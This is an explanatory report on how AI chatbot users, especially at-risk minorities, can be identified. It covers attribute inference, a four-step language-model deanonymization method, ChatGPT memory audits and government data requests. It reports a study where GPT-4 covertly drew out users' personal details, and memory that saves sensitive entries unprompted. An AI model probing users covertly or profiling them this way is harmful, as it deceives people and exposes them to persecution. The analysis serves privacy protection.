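Providers have good reasons to want to know who uses their systems. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A banned fraudster can open a new account in minutes if he only needs a new email address, but a passport is harder to replace. Age checks also let a provider treat children differently from adults without relying on the age users enter.

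Child abuse is the strongest case for identifying users. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American center that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from software that recognizes new ones. Neither method needs the uploader's name, but identification later helps the police find the person and perhaps a child in danger.

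Anthropic doesn't say how many bans depended on an identity check, or how many people it banned only for using Claude from an unsupported country. About one in ten appeals succeeded (42,000 of 398,000), so a fair number of bans were mistakes.

An ID check seems easy to defend for a tool that could help someone break into computer networks, because the possible harm is large and few people need the tool. It is much harder to defend for a conversation about coming out. A provider that applies the same check to both burdens at-risk users because of abuse they had no part in. Some services avoid this problem for simple questions by allowing use without an account, which a later section covers.

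### Where the service is not offered

ChatGPT and Claude are not officially available in mainland China, Russia or Iran. A provider can enforce this by refusing IP addresses, phone numbers and payment cards from those countries. China can also block access itself, since its 2023 rules let the internet regulator call for "technical measures" against foreign AI services that break Chinese law.

Many people in these countries have good reason to prefer a foreign chatbot, because a domestic provider may have to verify their identity and comply with demands from the local police. They need workarounds to reach a foreign one, and each workaround involves another party who may learn what they are doing. The risks below follow from how the workarounds operate, rather than from documented prosecutions.

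- **VPN.** A virtual private network sends the user's traffic through a server in another country. The operator sees a connection to the VPN and no longer sees the chatbot's address, while the provider sees the VPN's address and no longer sees hers. The VPN company can see both, although not normally the words. If it keeps logs, or the state secretly runs it, the user has moved the risk rather than removed it. A dropped connection can also expose her real address to the provider, and in some states using an unapproved VPN is itself an offense.
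- **Borrowed number.** A cousin abroad can receive the sign-up code and read it out. The account then points to the cousin, who may be able to recover it later and read the chats. A website that rents out numbers can do the same, and it may rent the number to another customer next week.
- **Resold account.** The seller knows the original password and often controls the email address that can reset it. He may sell the same account to several people, who can then read one another's history. If the buyer pays through a local payment app, the app also has a record tying her real name to the seller.

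Some sellers offer a relay, a website that passes each question to the foreign chatbot and returns the answer. A relay is riskier than a VPN because its operator can read and keep every word. A user who deletes her chats from ChatGPT still has no control over the relay's copy.

Governments can close these routes too. In June 2026, Russia was considering a ban on registering eSIMs (software SIM cards) from abroad, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia weighs tighter rules on M2M SIM cards and eSIMs* (2026).

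The workarounds also make an honest user look like a fraudster. She has a foreign phone number, an IP address she shares with thousands of other VPN customers and perhaps a card in another person's name. If this triggers an identity check, she must abandon the account or upload a passport from a country where she isn't supposed to have an account.

### Finding one person without a name

Suppose an investigator has only four facts about an account, all from the provider's usage records, and no phone number, payment card or passport. The user lives in a city of 10 million people. Her IP address places her in an area with 1 in 100 of the city's residents, or 100,000 people. About 1 in 200 of them have her phone model, which leaves 500. Of those, 1 in 20 use her language setting, which leaves 25. She was online at an hour when 1 in 10 people are online, which leaves about 2.5 people.

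This calculation assumes that the four facts are independent, but they rarely are. Neighbors tend to have similar incomes, buy similar phones and speak the same language. If 1 in 50 people in her area have that phone, and 1 in 4 of those use that language setting, the list shrinks only to 2,000 and then to 500. The hour of use reduces it to 50. The simple calculation therefore exaggerates how easy it is to find someone who resembles her neighbors, in this case by a factor of 20.

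For somebody who stands out, the error is in the opposite direction. Consider a user whose phone is set to Uyghur in a district where almost everyone speaks Chinese. One in 20 people in the city may use that setting, but only 1 in 1,000 in her district do. Matching on the phone model again leaves 500 people, adding the language leaves an expected 0.5, and adding the hour leaves 0.05. With so few expected matches, she is almost certainly the only one. Members of a persecuted ethnic minority are more exposed to this than Salma is, because a phone's settings can show a person's language but not her sexuality.

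A date of birth narrows the list even faster. Seventy years contain about 25,600 possible dates, so a city of 10 million has roughly 390 people for each one. Also knowing the person's area would reduce that to about four. The date of birth that OpenAI may receive after an age check could therefore help identify a user, even though Persona deletes the selfie.

In practice, an IP address may reveal the city but not the district. The mobile operator can narrow the location because it knows which mast each phone used, and it can usually identify a phone's model from its IMEI. It can also compare traffic from several evenings to see whose phone contacted the chatbot each time. The police could also question all 50 people in the earlier example without first identifying the user, though 49 of them would have had nothing to do with the account.

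## What can be inferred from conversations

An investigator who can read a user's chats as well as the usage records has far more evidence about her, even if she never mentions her religion, sexuality or ethnicity. An inferred attribute is a characteristic that a person or software deduces from what someone writes or does.

### How a model guesses what a user has not written

A language model learns from text which words tend to appear together, and therefore which kinds of people tend to write them. A user who asks how to make up for missed days of Ramadan is probably Muslim, and one who asks for vegetarian fasting recipes and a temple's opening hours is probably Hindu. Mentioning a street, bus route or local dish can place a user in a district where most people belong to one ethnic group.

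What users write about their relationships can reveal their sexuality, especially when grammar shows their gender. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) includes a ChatGPT message in Portuguese that means "He is my boyfriend, we've been together for some time". The study's software classified it as family life and relationships, not sexual orientation. But Portuguese adjectives can show the speaker's gender. If a user sent a message like this and wrote "estou cansado" ("I'm tired") in another chat, the masculine ending would show that he is a man. Together, the two messages would reveal that he is a man with a boyfriend, even if he never wrote that he is gay.

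People rarely state their sexuality outright. The software put only about 470 of the study's 1.24 million messages in the sexual orientation category.

Several weak clues can together show that a user probably belongs to a particular group. Suppose 3 percent of users belong to the group, and its members are five times as likely as other people to ask a certain question. A user who asks it has about a 13 percent chance of belonging. A second clue of the same strength raises this to 44 percent and a third to 79 percent, if the clues are independent. Clues add up in a similar way for a language model, though it doesn't do this arithmetic explicitly, and a chatbot history can contain hundreds of them.

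### How accurate the guesses are

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave the first large demonstration that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. They asked nine models to guess eight attributes, including location, age, sex, income and place of birth, from 520 public Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2 percent of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for "a hook turn" at an intersection, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

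The researchers did not know the Reddit users' true details, so they labeled the profiles themselves from the comments and kept only the labels they felt quite certain about. The 85 percent figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about details a human could work out, which is a weaker result than being right about 85 percent of people. The larger change was that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers did.

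Removing the obvious clues helped only partly. After a commercial tool deleted place names, ages, dates and organizations from the comments, GPT-4 still guessed the commenter's location correctly about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent.

Zaman and Garimella tested how well a language model could infer users' attributes from their real ChatGPT histories, checking its guesses against the users' own survey answers. In February 2026 they collected complete histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1,057 of whom had written enough to analyze. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, first removed messages in which users described themselves, such as "I am a single mom of two", then guessed each user's attributes from the rest. The scores below are weighted F1, which penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect result.

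| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Religion (212 Indian users) | 0.71 | Not reported |

Anyone can download Llama 3.3, so a security service could run it on its own computers, where no provider could refuse the request.

The score for country is less meaningful because Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names. The score for religion may not show that religion can be inferred from conversations. If 80 percent of the Indian users were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score about 0.71. The same users' YouTube searches gave a more convincing 0.83, because people had searched for topics such as how to perform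 Muslim prayers.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, failed to identify the country of nearly half of the Pakistanis, and did not get the age bracket right for any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

Neither experiment tested sexuality or ethnicity. Zaman and Garimella had data on caste but chose not to test it because they did not want to legitimize caste profiling. A model could probably infer sexuality from a long history in many cases, but these accuracy figures don't show how often.

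A chatbot can also draw out clues that a user has not volunteered. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to chat normally while secretly trying to learn its partner's age, sex and place of residence. It guessed correctly 59 percent of the time. Its partners were also GPT-4, playing invented people with instructions not to reveal these details, so the experiment shows only that such a chatbot is possible. The operator of a relay or a state-controlled companion app would be well placed to build one.

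### From anonymous text to a name

To identify a user they have guessed is gay, someone would still have to link his anonymous text to a named person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for nearly all of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

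A second test used text closer to a chatbot log. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about how they used AI in their work. The researchers tried their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had no way to confirm the nine. In the other 22 cases, it refused or gave no name.

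To see how the method works with more people, the researchers also ran it in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. This took four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model summarizes what each person's text reveals, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to those of the profile.
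3. **Reason.** A language model picks the most likely match from the 100, and a stronger one checks it.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model rates its confidence, and the attacker ignores any match below a chosen level.

When set so that 99 percent of the matches it named were correct, the method found 45 percent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method without language models. The share it found fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. When 90 percent of its matches were correct, it found 68 percent of the accounts in a pool of 1,000 candidates and 55 percent in a pool of 89,000.

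These results probably overstate the danger to an average user. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide their identity, and they leave more clues than people who are. The method also needs other records to match the text against. Salma's remark about her teaching job could be enough for an agent to name her if the school lists its staff online. If it doesn't, a stranger abroad would probably fail to identify her, but her own government may well have a register of teachers.

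### What ChatGPT's memory records

ChatGPT's memory can already contain some of what someone would otherwise have to infer from conversations, because it stores short statements about the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) audited 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with the memory entries ChatGPT had saved. The conversations came from the same donated histories.

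Llama 3.3 found personal health data in 21.31 percent of the conversations. Much of it was mild, such as diet, sleep, or an age given to clarify a medical question. About 3.6 percent of all conversations fell into the two highest risk levels, which cover named clinics, patient numbers and stigmatized conditions such as HIV, mental illness and addiction. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the model's classifications and accepted 188. However, the model was instructed to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user explicitly wrote otherwise, so it may have counted some questions about relatives.

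The memory data consisted of 7,051 entries from 766 users. ChatGPT saved 95.36 percent of the entries without an explicit request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this" in four languages, so they may have missed a few unusual ones. But *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same figure, 96 percent, in 2,050 entries from users mostly in Europe and the United States.

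Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. One entry, with details altered for privacy, records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". The entry would stay in the profile after the cough had gone, and ChatGPT could treat it as a permanent fact. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers give examples but don't count how often it happened. Their figures also suggest that memory is somewhat less likely to keep the most sensitive material. Stigmatized conditions made up 8.13 percent of health disclosures in conversations but 4.66 percent of those in memory. For symptoms, the shares were 16.02 and 4.31 percent.

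The audit also gives inconsistent figures for how much of the memory concerns health. By category, 41 percent of entries do, but the risk scores rate 82 percent of entries as containing no personal health data, which leaves 18 percent. This discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that ChatGPT saved nearly everything unprompted.

The same could happen with sexuality. If Salma spends a week wondering whether she is a lesbian, an entry like "User is questioning her sexuality" could still be there a year later, possibly after she has deleted the chats. OpenAI's documentation states that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, but Dash and colleagues found that 7 percent of entries contained data in the special categories of European privacy law, which include health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Most of these entries concerned health.

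Memory entries can also be wrong. Dash and colleagues used another language model to compare each entry with what the user had written. By this measure, 77 percent of entries restated the user's words, 14 percent were reasonable inferences, and 9 percent had little or no support. One user's request for "bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana". The same kind of error, such as recording "User is gay" after a question about gay bars, could put a person in prison.

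Both studies examined an older version of ChatGPT's memory. By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the list of entries with a "Memory Summary" as the default, although users could switch back. Zaman and Hoque found that exported data no longer seemed to include the entries, so users may now find it harder to check what ChatGPT has recorded about them.

### Why a label is easier to search for than a transcript

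An investigator trying to find every lesbian among a provider's users could search the transcripts for "lesbian", but the results would include students, novelists and people who campaign against homosexuality. The search would also miss a user who wrote only that she can't stop thinking about another woman. A memory entry, by contrast, records the system's conclusion about a user's sexuality in one plain sentence linked to her account.

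A user's memory entries also give a searcher much less to go through than her chats. The people in Zaman and Hoque's audit had sent 154 prompts for every memory entry. The entries are easy to separate from the chats because ChatGPT used a dedicated tool to write them. Dash and colleagues collected all of their 2,050 entries by filtering for that tool and a fixed phrase. OpenAI says it would have to decompress its older chats to search them, but it presumably keeps memory ready to read because ChatGPT needs it whenever a user starts a new conversation.

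A state with enough computing power could use a language model to read and label every transcript. Labels that are already stored save it that work, and they would also be useful to someone without that computing power, such as a police officer scrolling through Salma's settings.

### Why most of the people flagged would not belong to the group

Suppose a security service runs a classifier on 100,000 users, 3 percent of whom belong to the group it is looking for. The classifier finds 85 percent of that group's members and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else.

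| | In the group | Not in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,550 | 9,700 | 12,250 |
| Not flagged | 450 | 87,300 | 87,750 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 12,250 people, but only 2,550 of them (about 21 percent) belong to the group. The group is so small that 10 percent of everyone else is many more people than 85 percent of its members.

A second test of the same accuracy, applied only to the 12,250 people on the list, would leave about 2,170 members and 970 others, so 69 percent of the remaining list would be members. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models that have learned the same stereotypes would probably make many of the same mistakes.

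Even the first list would be useful to the security service. A user on it is about seven times as likely to belong to the group as a user chosen at random, so the police could use the list to decide whose phones to search first.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

China has used inference from data against an ethnic minority through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a policing system in Xinjiang. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes the IJOP as one of the main systems the Chinese authorities use for mass surveillance in the region. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use to connect to the platform and reverse-engineered it between January 2018 and February 2019. Officials used the app to record personal information and behavior they considered suspicious, according to Outlook India. The platform combines data about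 people and flags those it rates as potentially threatening, and the authorities send some of them to "political education" camps, according to a summary of the report from the Social Science Research Council.

The case shows that a state has detained people based on inferences from data, but it is not evidence that any state has done so with AI conversations. The platform did not use chatbot logs, and Human Rights Watch finished examining the app more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

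Human Rights Watch (2020) later received a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The platform had apparently flagged them before officials assessed each case. Human Rights Watch concluded that the program selected people arbitrarily. People could be selected for lawful, everyday things such as travel and personal relationships, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called this kind of predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression.

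If Wang is right, the authorities did not need the platform to be accurate. A persecuting state may accept a list that is 79 percent wrong because the people on it suffer for the mistakes. The state doesn't have to prove anything in a fair trial, and detaining the wrong people still frightens others who resemble them. It may also consider missing a member of the group worse than detaining several outsiders.

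The 9,700 people whom the classifier wrongly flagged may have no way to clear their names. A man can't prove that he isn't gay, and the police would expect a gay man to deny it too. If they search his phone, they may find something else to charge him with, or messages that incriminate a friend. His family may also learn why the police came, and if they believe he is gay, he may be in as much danger from them as a gay man would be.

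## Government requests to AI providers and what transparency reports show

A security service has to get people's chats before it can run a classifier on them, and the simplest way is to ask the company that stores them. The main American AI providers publish rules for answering such requests, written mostly for American agencies. A foreign state usually has to go through the US government, a process the next section covers.

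### A request to OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI's Irish company provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Its American company provides it to most others, including Salma if she uses it, so American law governs requests for her data. Under OpenAI's policy, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a request from an American agency goes through five steps.

1. **Submission.** An officer files the request through Kodex, a web portal for government agencies. The request must name the responsible officer, describe the records the agency wants and the period they cover, and "unambiguously identify" the account.
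2. **Legal review.** OpenAI checks that the document is valid and can legally compel it to answer. It also commits to disclosing data only where this is consistent with international human rights law.
3. **The order.** For non-content data, the agency needs at least a subpoena, which a prosecutor can often issue without asking a judge. For content data it needs a search warrant or the equivalent. A judge grants a warrant only on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.
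4. **Notice.** OpenAI tells the user before it hands anything over, which gives her a chance to object. It doesn't do so if the law forbids it, and it may also stay silent in exceptional cases, such as when notice could put somebody in danger. Once a gag order expires, OpenAI tells the user what it disclosed.
5. **Disclosure.** OpenAI sends the agency only the data that the order specifies.

The last rule protects users less than it seems to, because a warrant can specify everything in an account. If police investigating a woman for fraud obtain her whole account, they also receive any questions she asked the chatbot about her sexuality.

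The lower requirement for non-content data can also put a user at risk. A subpoena can produce Salma's name, email address and payment details, though not her question. If an informant has already given the police a screenshot of the question, her name is all they still need. OpenAI's Irish company is stricter and requires Irish authorities to get a judge's authorization for any user data.

### How other providers' rules differ

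Microsoft, like OpenAI, requires a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content, or the local equivalents. Anthropic promises to disclose data only under "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant, but doesn't specify which it requires for chats. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has criticized this wording as imprecise. But Anthropic's transparency reports give a search warrant as their example of a demand for content, so Anthropic probably requires a warrant for chats, as OpenAI does.

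Anthropic also promises to notify users of requests for their data, except when the law forbids it, in emergencies, or when children are at risk. If an agency wants data from a business account, Anthropic will generally ask it to approach the business first. Whether an employee's chats are disclosed may then depend on how willing her employer is to resist the request, and the employer would learn that the agency is interested in her.

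The policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, points out that this wording is ambiguous, because a police officer could argue that a subpoena is enough for chats. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and its duty to assist the police under China's Cybersecurity Law probably matters more than anything in its own policy.

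### Why American police need a warrant for chats

A provider can change its policy, so it matters whether the law would still require a warrant. The main statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, restricts what companies that carry or store people's communications may give the government. Congress wrote it long before today's chatbots, and a "communication" might seem to need a person at each end.

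Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers both a user's prompts and the chatbot's replies. The argument relies on court rulings, which for over 20 years have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, although there is only a computer at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as "contents", the category with the strongest protection. Two other specialists, Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, reached the same conclusion about prompts from the Act's legislative history.

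Federal agencies have acted as if this were correct. The agent who applied for the first known ChatGPT warrant cited the Act, and the FBI got a warrant for a suspect's Grok prompts. Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the citation from his usual template.

A warrant is the only barrier to disclosure, because the law does not give conversations with a chatbot the special protection it gives to secrets told to a lawyer, doctor or therapist. Levenson (2026), in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that a court could require his company to produce such conversations.

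### What the transparency reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the government requests they receive. The table gives OpenAI's figures for four of the five half-years from January 2024 to June 2026, and Anthropic's for three. The number in parentheses is how many requests led the company to disclose data.

| Provider and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
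| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 37 requests received in the first half of 2024 and 794 two years later, about 21 times as many. These headline figures do not count disclosures.

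User growth can't explain much of this increase. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by an eighth, from about 800 million in October 2025 to about 900 million in March 2026, while requests rose more than two and a half times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Pfefferkorn predicted this in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, arguing that more investigators make requests once they hear that a company has useful data and answers valid orders. OpenAI's reports of child abuse material may also account for some of the increase, because the police may need an account's details to follow one up. OpenAI sent 126,597 of these reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

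In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83 percent of content requests and 65 percent of non-content requests. The higher rate for content requests makes sense because a judge has normally approved the warrant before OpenAI receives it. Anthropic received far fewer requests but showed a similar pattern, disclosing data for both of its content requests and 7 of its 20 non-content requests. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. Anthropic's figures come from the latest report on its Transparency Hub as of the hub's July 2026 update.

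A request can cover several accounts. OpenAI's 62 content disclosures in that half-year involved 84 accounts, and its 146 non-content disclosures involved 307. If OpenAI had 800 million users, police got the chats of about one in 9.5 million through this route, which is a very small risk for the average user. But requests could grow much further. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, reports that Meta received 374,516 government requests in the first half of 2025, about 470 times OpenAI's latest figure. Meta's total covers the whole company, so it does not show how many requests concerned its AI assistant.

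### What the figures cannot show

Neither company's reports break the requests down by country or by suspected crime. The 146 content requests in the first half of 2026 could all have come from American police investigating murder and child abuse, or a few could have come from a country where Salma's question is a crime. The average risk of one in 9.5 million is therefore a poor guide to her own risk, since a small group could face nearly all the danger from one persistent government without changing the average.

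Transparency reports can give more detail. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, lists orders from EU member states by country and type of content in its *Government Information Requests* report, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. OpenAI and Anthropic publish separate reports under the same law, but a breakdown limited to EU states would not show a request from Uganda.

Transparency reports give the number of US national security requests only as a range. The US government can demand chats and account data under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and limited information about a user's identity through national security letters. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported both the number of these demands and the number of accounts affected as "0-249". The true number of demands could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the 75 ordinary content requests in the same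 period. Anthropic publishes its range once a year with a year's delay, and its range for 2024 was 0 to 99.

Disclosure rates are also weak evidence of how strongly a company resists government requests. OpenAI gave no data in response to 78 of 224 non-content requests. It may have refused on principle, found a mistake in the paperwork, or had no data on the account, and the reports don't separate these reasons.

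Some disclosures are missing from the figures altogether:

- **Civil cases.** A party to a lawsuit can demand a user's data, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure for this. The 20 million conversations that the news publishers obtained are therefore not in the table.
- **Referrals.** A provider can report a user to the police without a request. OpenAI made over 200 of these proactive referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).
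- **Phones.** The police can read a chat on a suspect's own device without contacting the provider.

*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and civil society organizations concerned with online privacy and free expression. The group is preparing a report on how governments use legal processes to get data from generative AI. One participant, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that agents probably increase the amount of data a government can request, but only if the provider has kept that data in a form it can link to the user.

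### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

All of this applies when the police already know whose account they want. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a warrant in which investigators had only the prompts and asked OpenAI who had typed them.

US investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. While chatting with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and pasted in examples. One was "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?", according to heise online's *Precedent*. Another was a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A." Neither was related to the crime, but together the prompts and ChatGPT's replies were distinctive enough to identify the user.

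The agent obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to find the account and hand over the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the authorities have arrested a suspect. A court in Maine later unsealed the warrant. Forbes, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Other such warrants may still be under seal.

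Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly drawn. The agent had strong evidence against one person, and a second account is very unlikely to have had the same exchange with ChatGPT. She worries about a broader version, which she calls a "reverse prompt warrant", that would order a provider to identify everyone who entered a given prompt. Google has received similar orders for search terms. An order to identify everyone who searched for the address of an arson might find the arsonist, but it could also find party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier.

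The wording of the prompt greatly affects how many users an order identifies. Suppose a million people in a country use ChatGPT, and over a year 1 in 500 of them asks whether their feelings for a friend mean they are gay. An order for that question would return 2,000 accounts, including those of parents asking on behalf of a child. A hostile state with no suspects and no evidence against any individual could obtain this list from OpenAI and use it as it would use a classifier's output.

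It is unclear whether OpenAI could produce the list. It told the court in the New York Times case that its older logs are hard to search. Yet it found the administrator's account, perhaps because the agent knew roughly when the administrator had used ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn infers that a company able to find one account from a prompt could probably find several. OpenAI's rule that a request must "unambiguously identify" the account gives it a reason to refuse a broad order, but nobody outside the company knows how it would apply the rule when 2,000 accounts match.

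### What Chatrie v. United States decided

*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, is the closest the US Supreme Court has come to this problem. The case arose from the May 2019 robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside a certain area at a certain time.

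The search had three steps, according to a law firm's client alert on Mondaq. Google first gave the police anonymized locations for all 19 devices it had recorded within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police then wanted more data on all 19, and limited their request to nine only because Google insisted. For those nine, Google supplied two hours of movements, including movements outside the 150-meter radius. Finally, it named three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

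The government argued that this was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches. It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people may lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. It also argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search.

The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. The Court reasoned that "whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds", so the amount of data makes no difference.

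The Chatrie ruling doesn't mention chatbot conversations, so lawyers have to argue by analogy. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw two questions from it. The first is how sensitive the data is, and chats would easily qualify as sensitive. The second is whether the user shared the data because she wanted the company to see or use it. A government lawyer could argue that a chatbot user did, since she types her question so that the company's system will process it, whereas a phone records its location automatically.

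A chatbot user probably wants a reply from the software, but does not want the company's staff or the police to read her question. An email user also relies on a company's computers to process her words. Best Lawyers makes a similar argument, citing *Warshak*, an earlier appeals court ruling that protects email. But a panel of lawyers warned that a court's view might depend on how a chatbot provider collects, stores and shares conversations, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. A provider that trains on chats by default may therefore weaken its users' legal position.

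*Chatrie* is also in tension with Judge Stein's argument in the New York Times case that ChatGPT users disclose their words voluntarily. The Supreme Court has now rejected much the same reasoning for phone location data, although its decision concerns government searches, not evidence in a private lawsuit.

The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was lawful, which depends on whether it was specific enough and rested on probable cause "at each step of the search process", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). For reverse-prompt warrants, this question is more important than whether police need a warrant, since they already tend to get one for chats.

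Laperruque and Ringrose describe two standards that courts could adopt. Under the strict one, the police would need probable cause to suspect every person whose data they search, which would rule out most geofence warrants. Under the looser one, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested during oral argument, it would be enough that everyone in the area could provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness.

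The looser standard is harder to apply to prompts because asking ChatGPT the same question as a criminal does not make someone a witness, whereas a person near the credit union may have seen the robber. Stricter treatment also has some support in state courts. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court recognized a privacy interest in Google search history and held that searching involves free expression.

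Because geofence warrants had grown to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, Google moved location histories onto users' phones and can no longer answer these warrants. This is a more reliable solution than litigation, but an AI provider would find it harder to copy while it offers users a searchable history on every device.

### Emergency requests, real and forged

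An emergency request does not go through a court. Under OpenAI's policy, the agency must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get an order, and show how the data would prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI then decides whether to disclose the data. Some exception of this kind is necessary, because it would be hard to defend a provider that waited two days for a judge while a kidnapper held a child.

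Emergency requests also create an opening for fraud. A provider can check a warrant with the court, but an emergency request may rest only on an officer's word, and the provider has to decide quickly. Bloomberg News reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers in 2021 in response to forged emergency requests. Snap's *Government Requests and Intellectual Property Takedown Notices* stresses the importance of verifying that a request comes from a genuine agency. OpenAI's portal should make requests harder to forge than they are by email, but a criminal who took over a real officer's account might still get through.

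A genuine officer can also lie to obtain a user's chats. Salma's father could report her missing, and a policeman who sympathizes with him could tell OpenAI that she is suicidal and that he needs her recent chats to find her. OpenAI's emergency rules do not exclude foreign agencies and allow it to withhold notice from the user, so she might never learn how her family found out.

OpenAI appears to have been cautious so far, disclosing data for only one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025. Anthropic received none in that period. Emergency requests to OpenAI nearly tripled to 28 in the first half of 2026. Meta made about 46,000 emergency disclosures in the first half of 2025, according to Voronoi, and reviewers handling that many requests have much less time for each. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports have no category for forged requests, so readers could not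 tell from the figures if one had succeeded.

### The case for access, and EFF's demands

Investigators want chat logs because people are unusually frank in them. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes an 18-year-old in Virginia who asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people if they stepped on his property "with hostile intent" and was later sentenced to 25 years for murder. In a Florida case from April 2026, prosecutors allege that, days before two students went missing, a man asked ChatGPT what would happen to a human in a garbage bag in a dumpster. Messages like these can help show a suspect's intent, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

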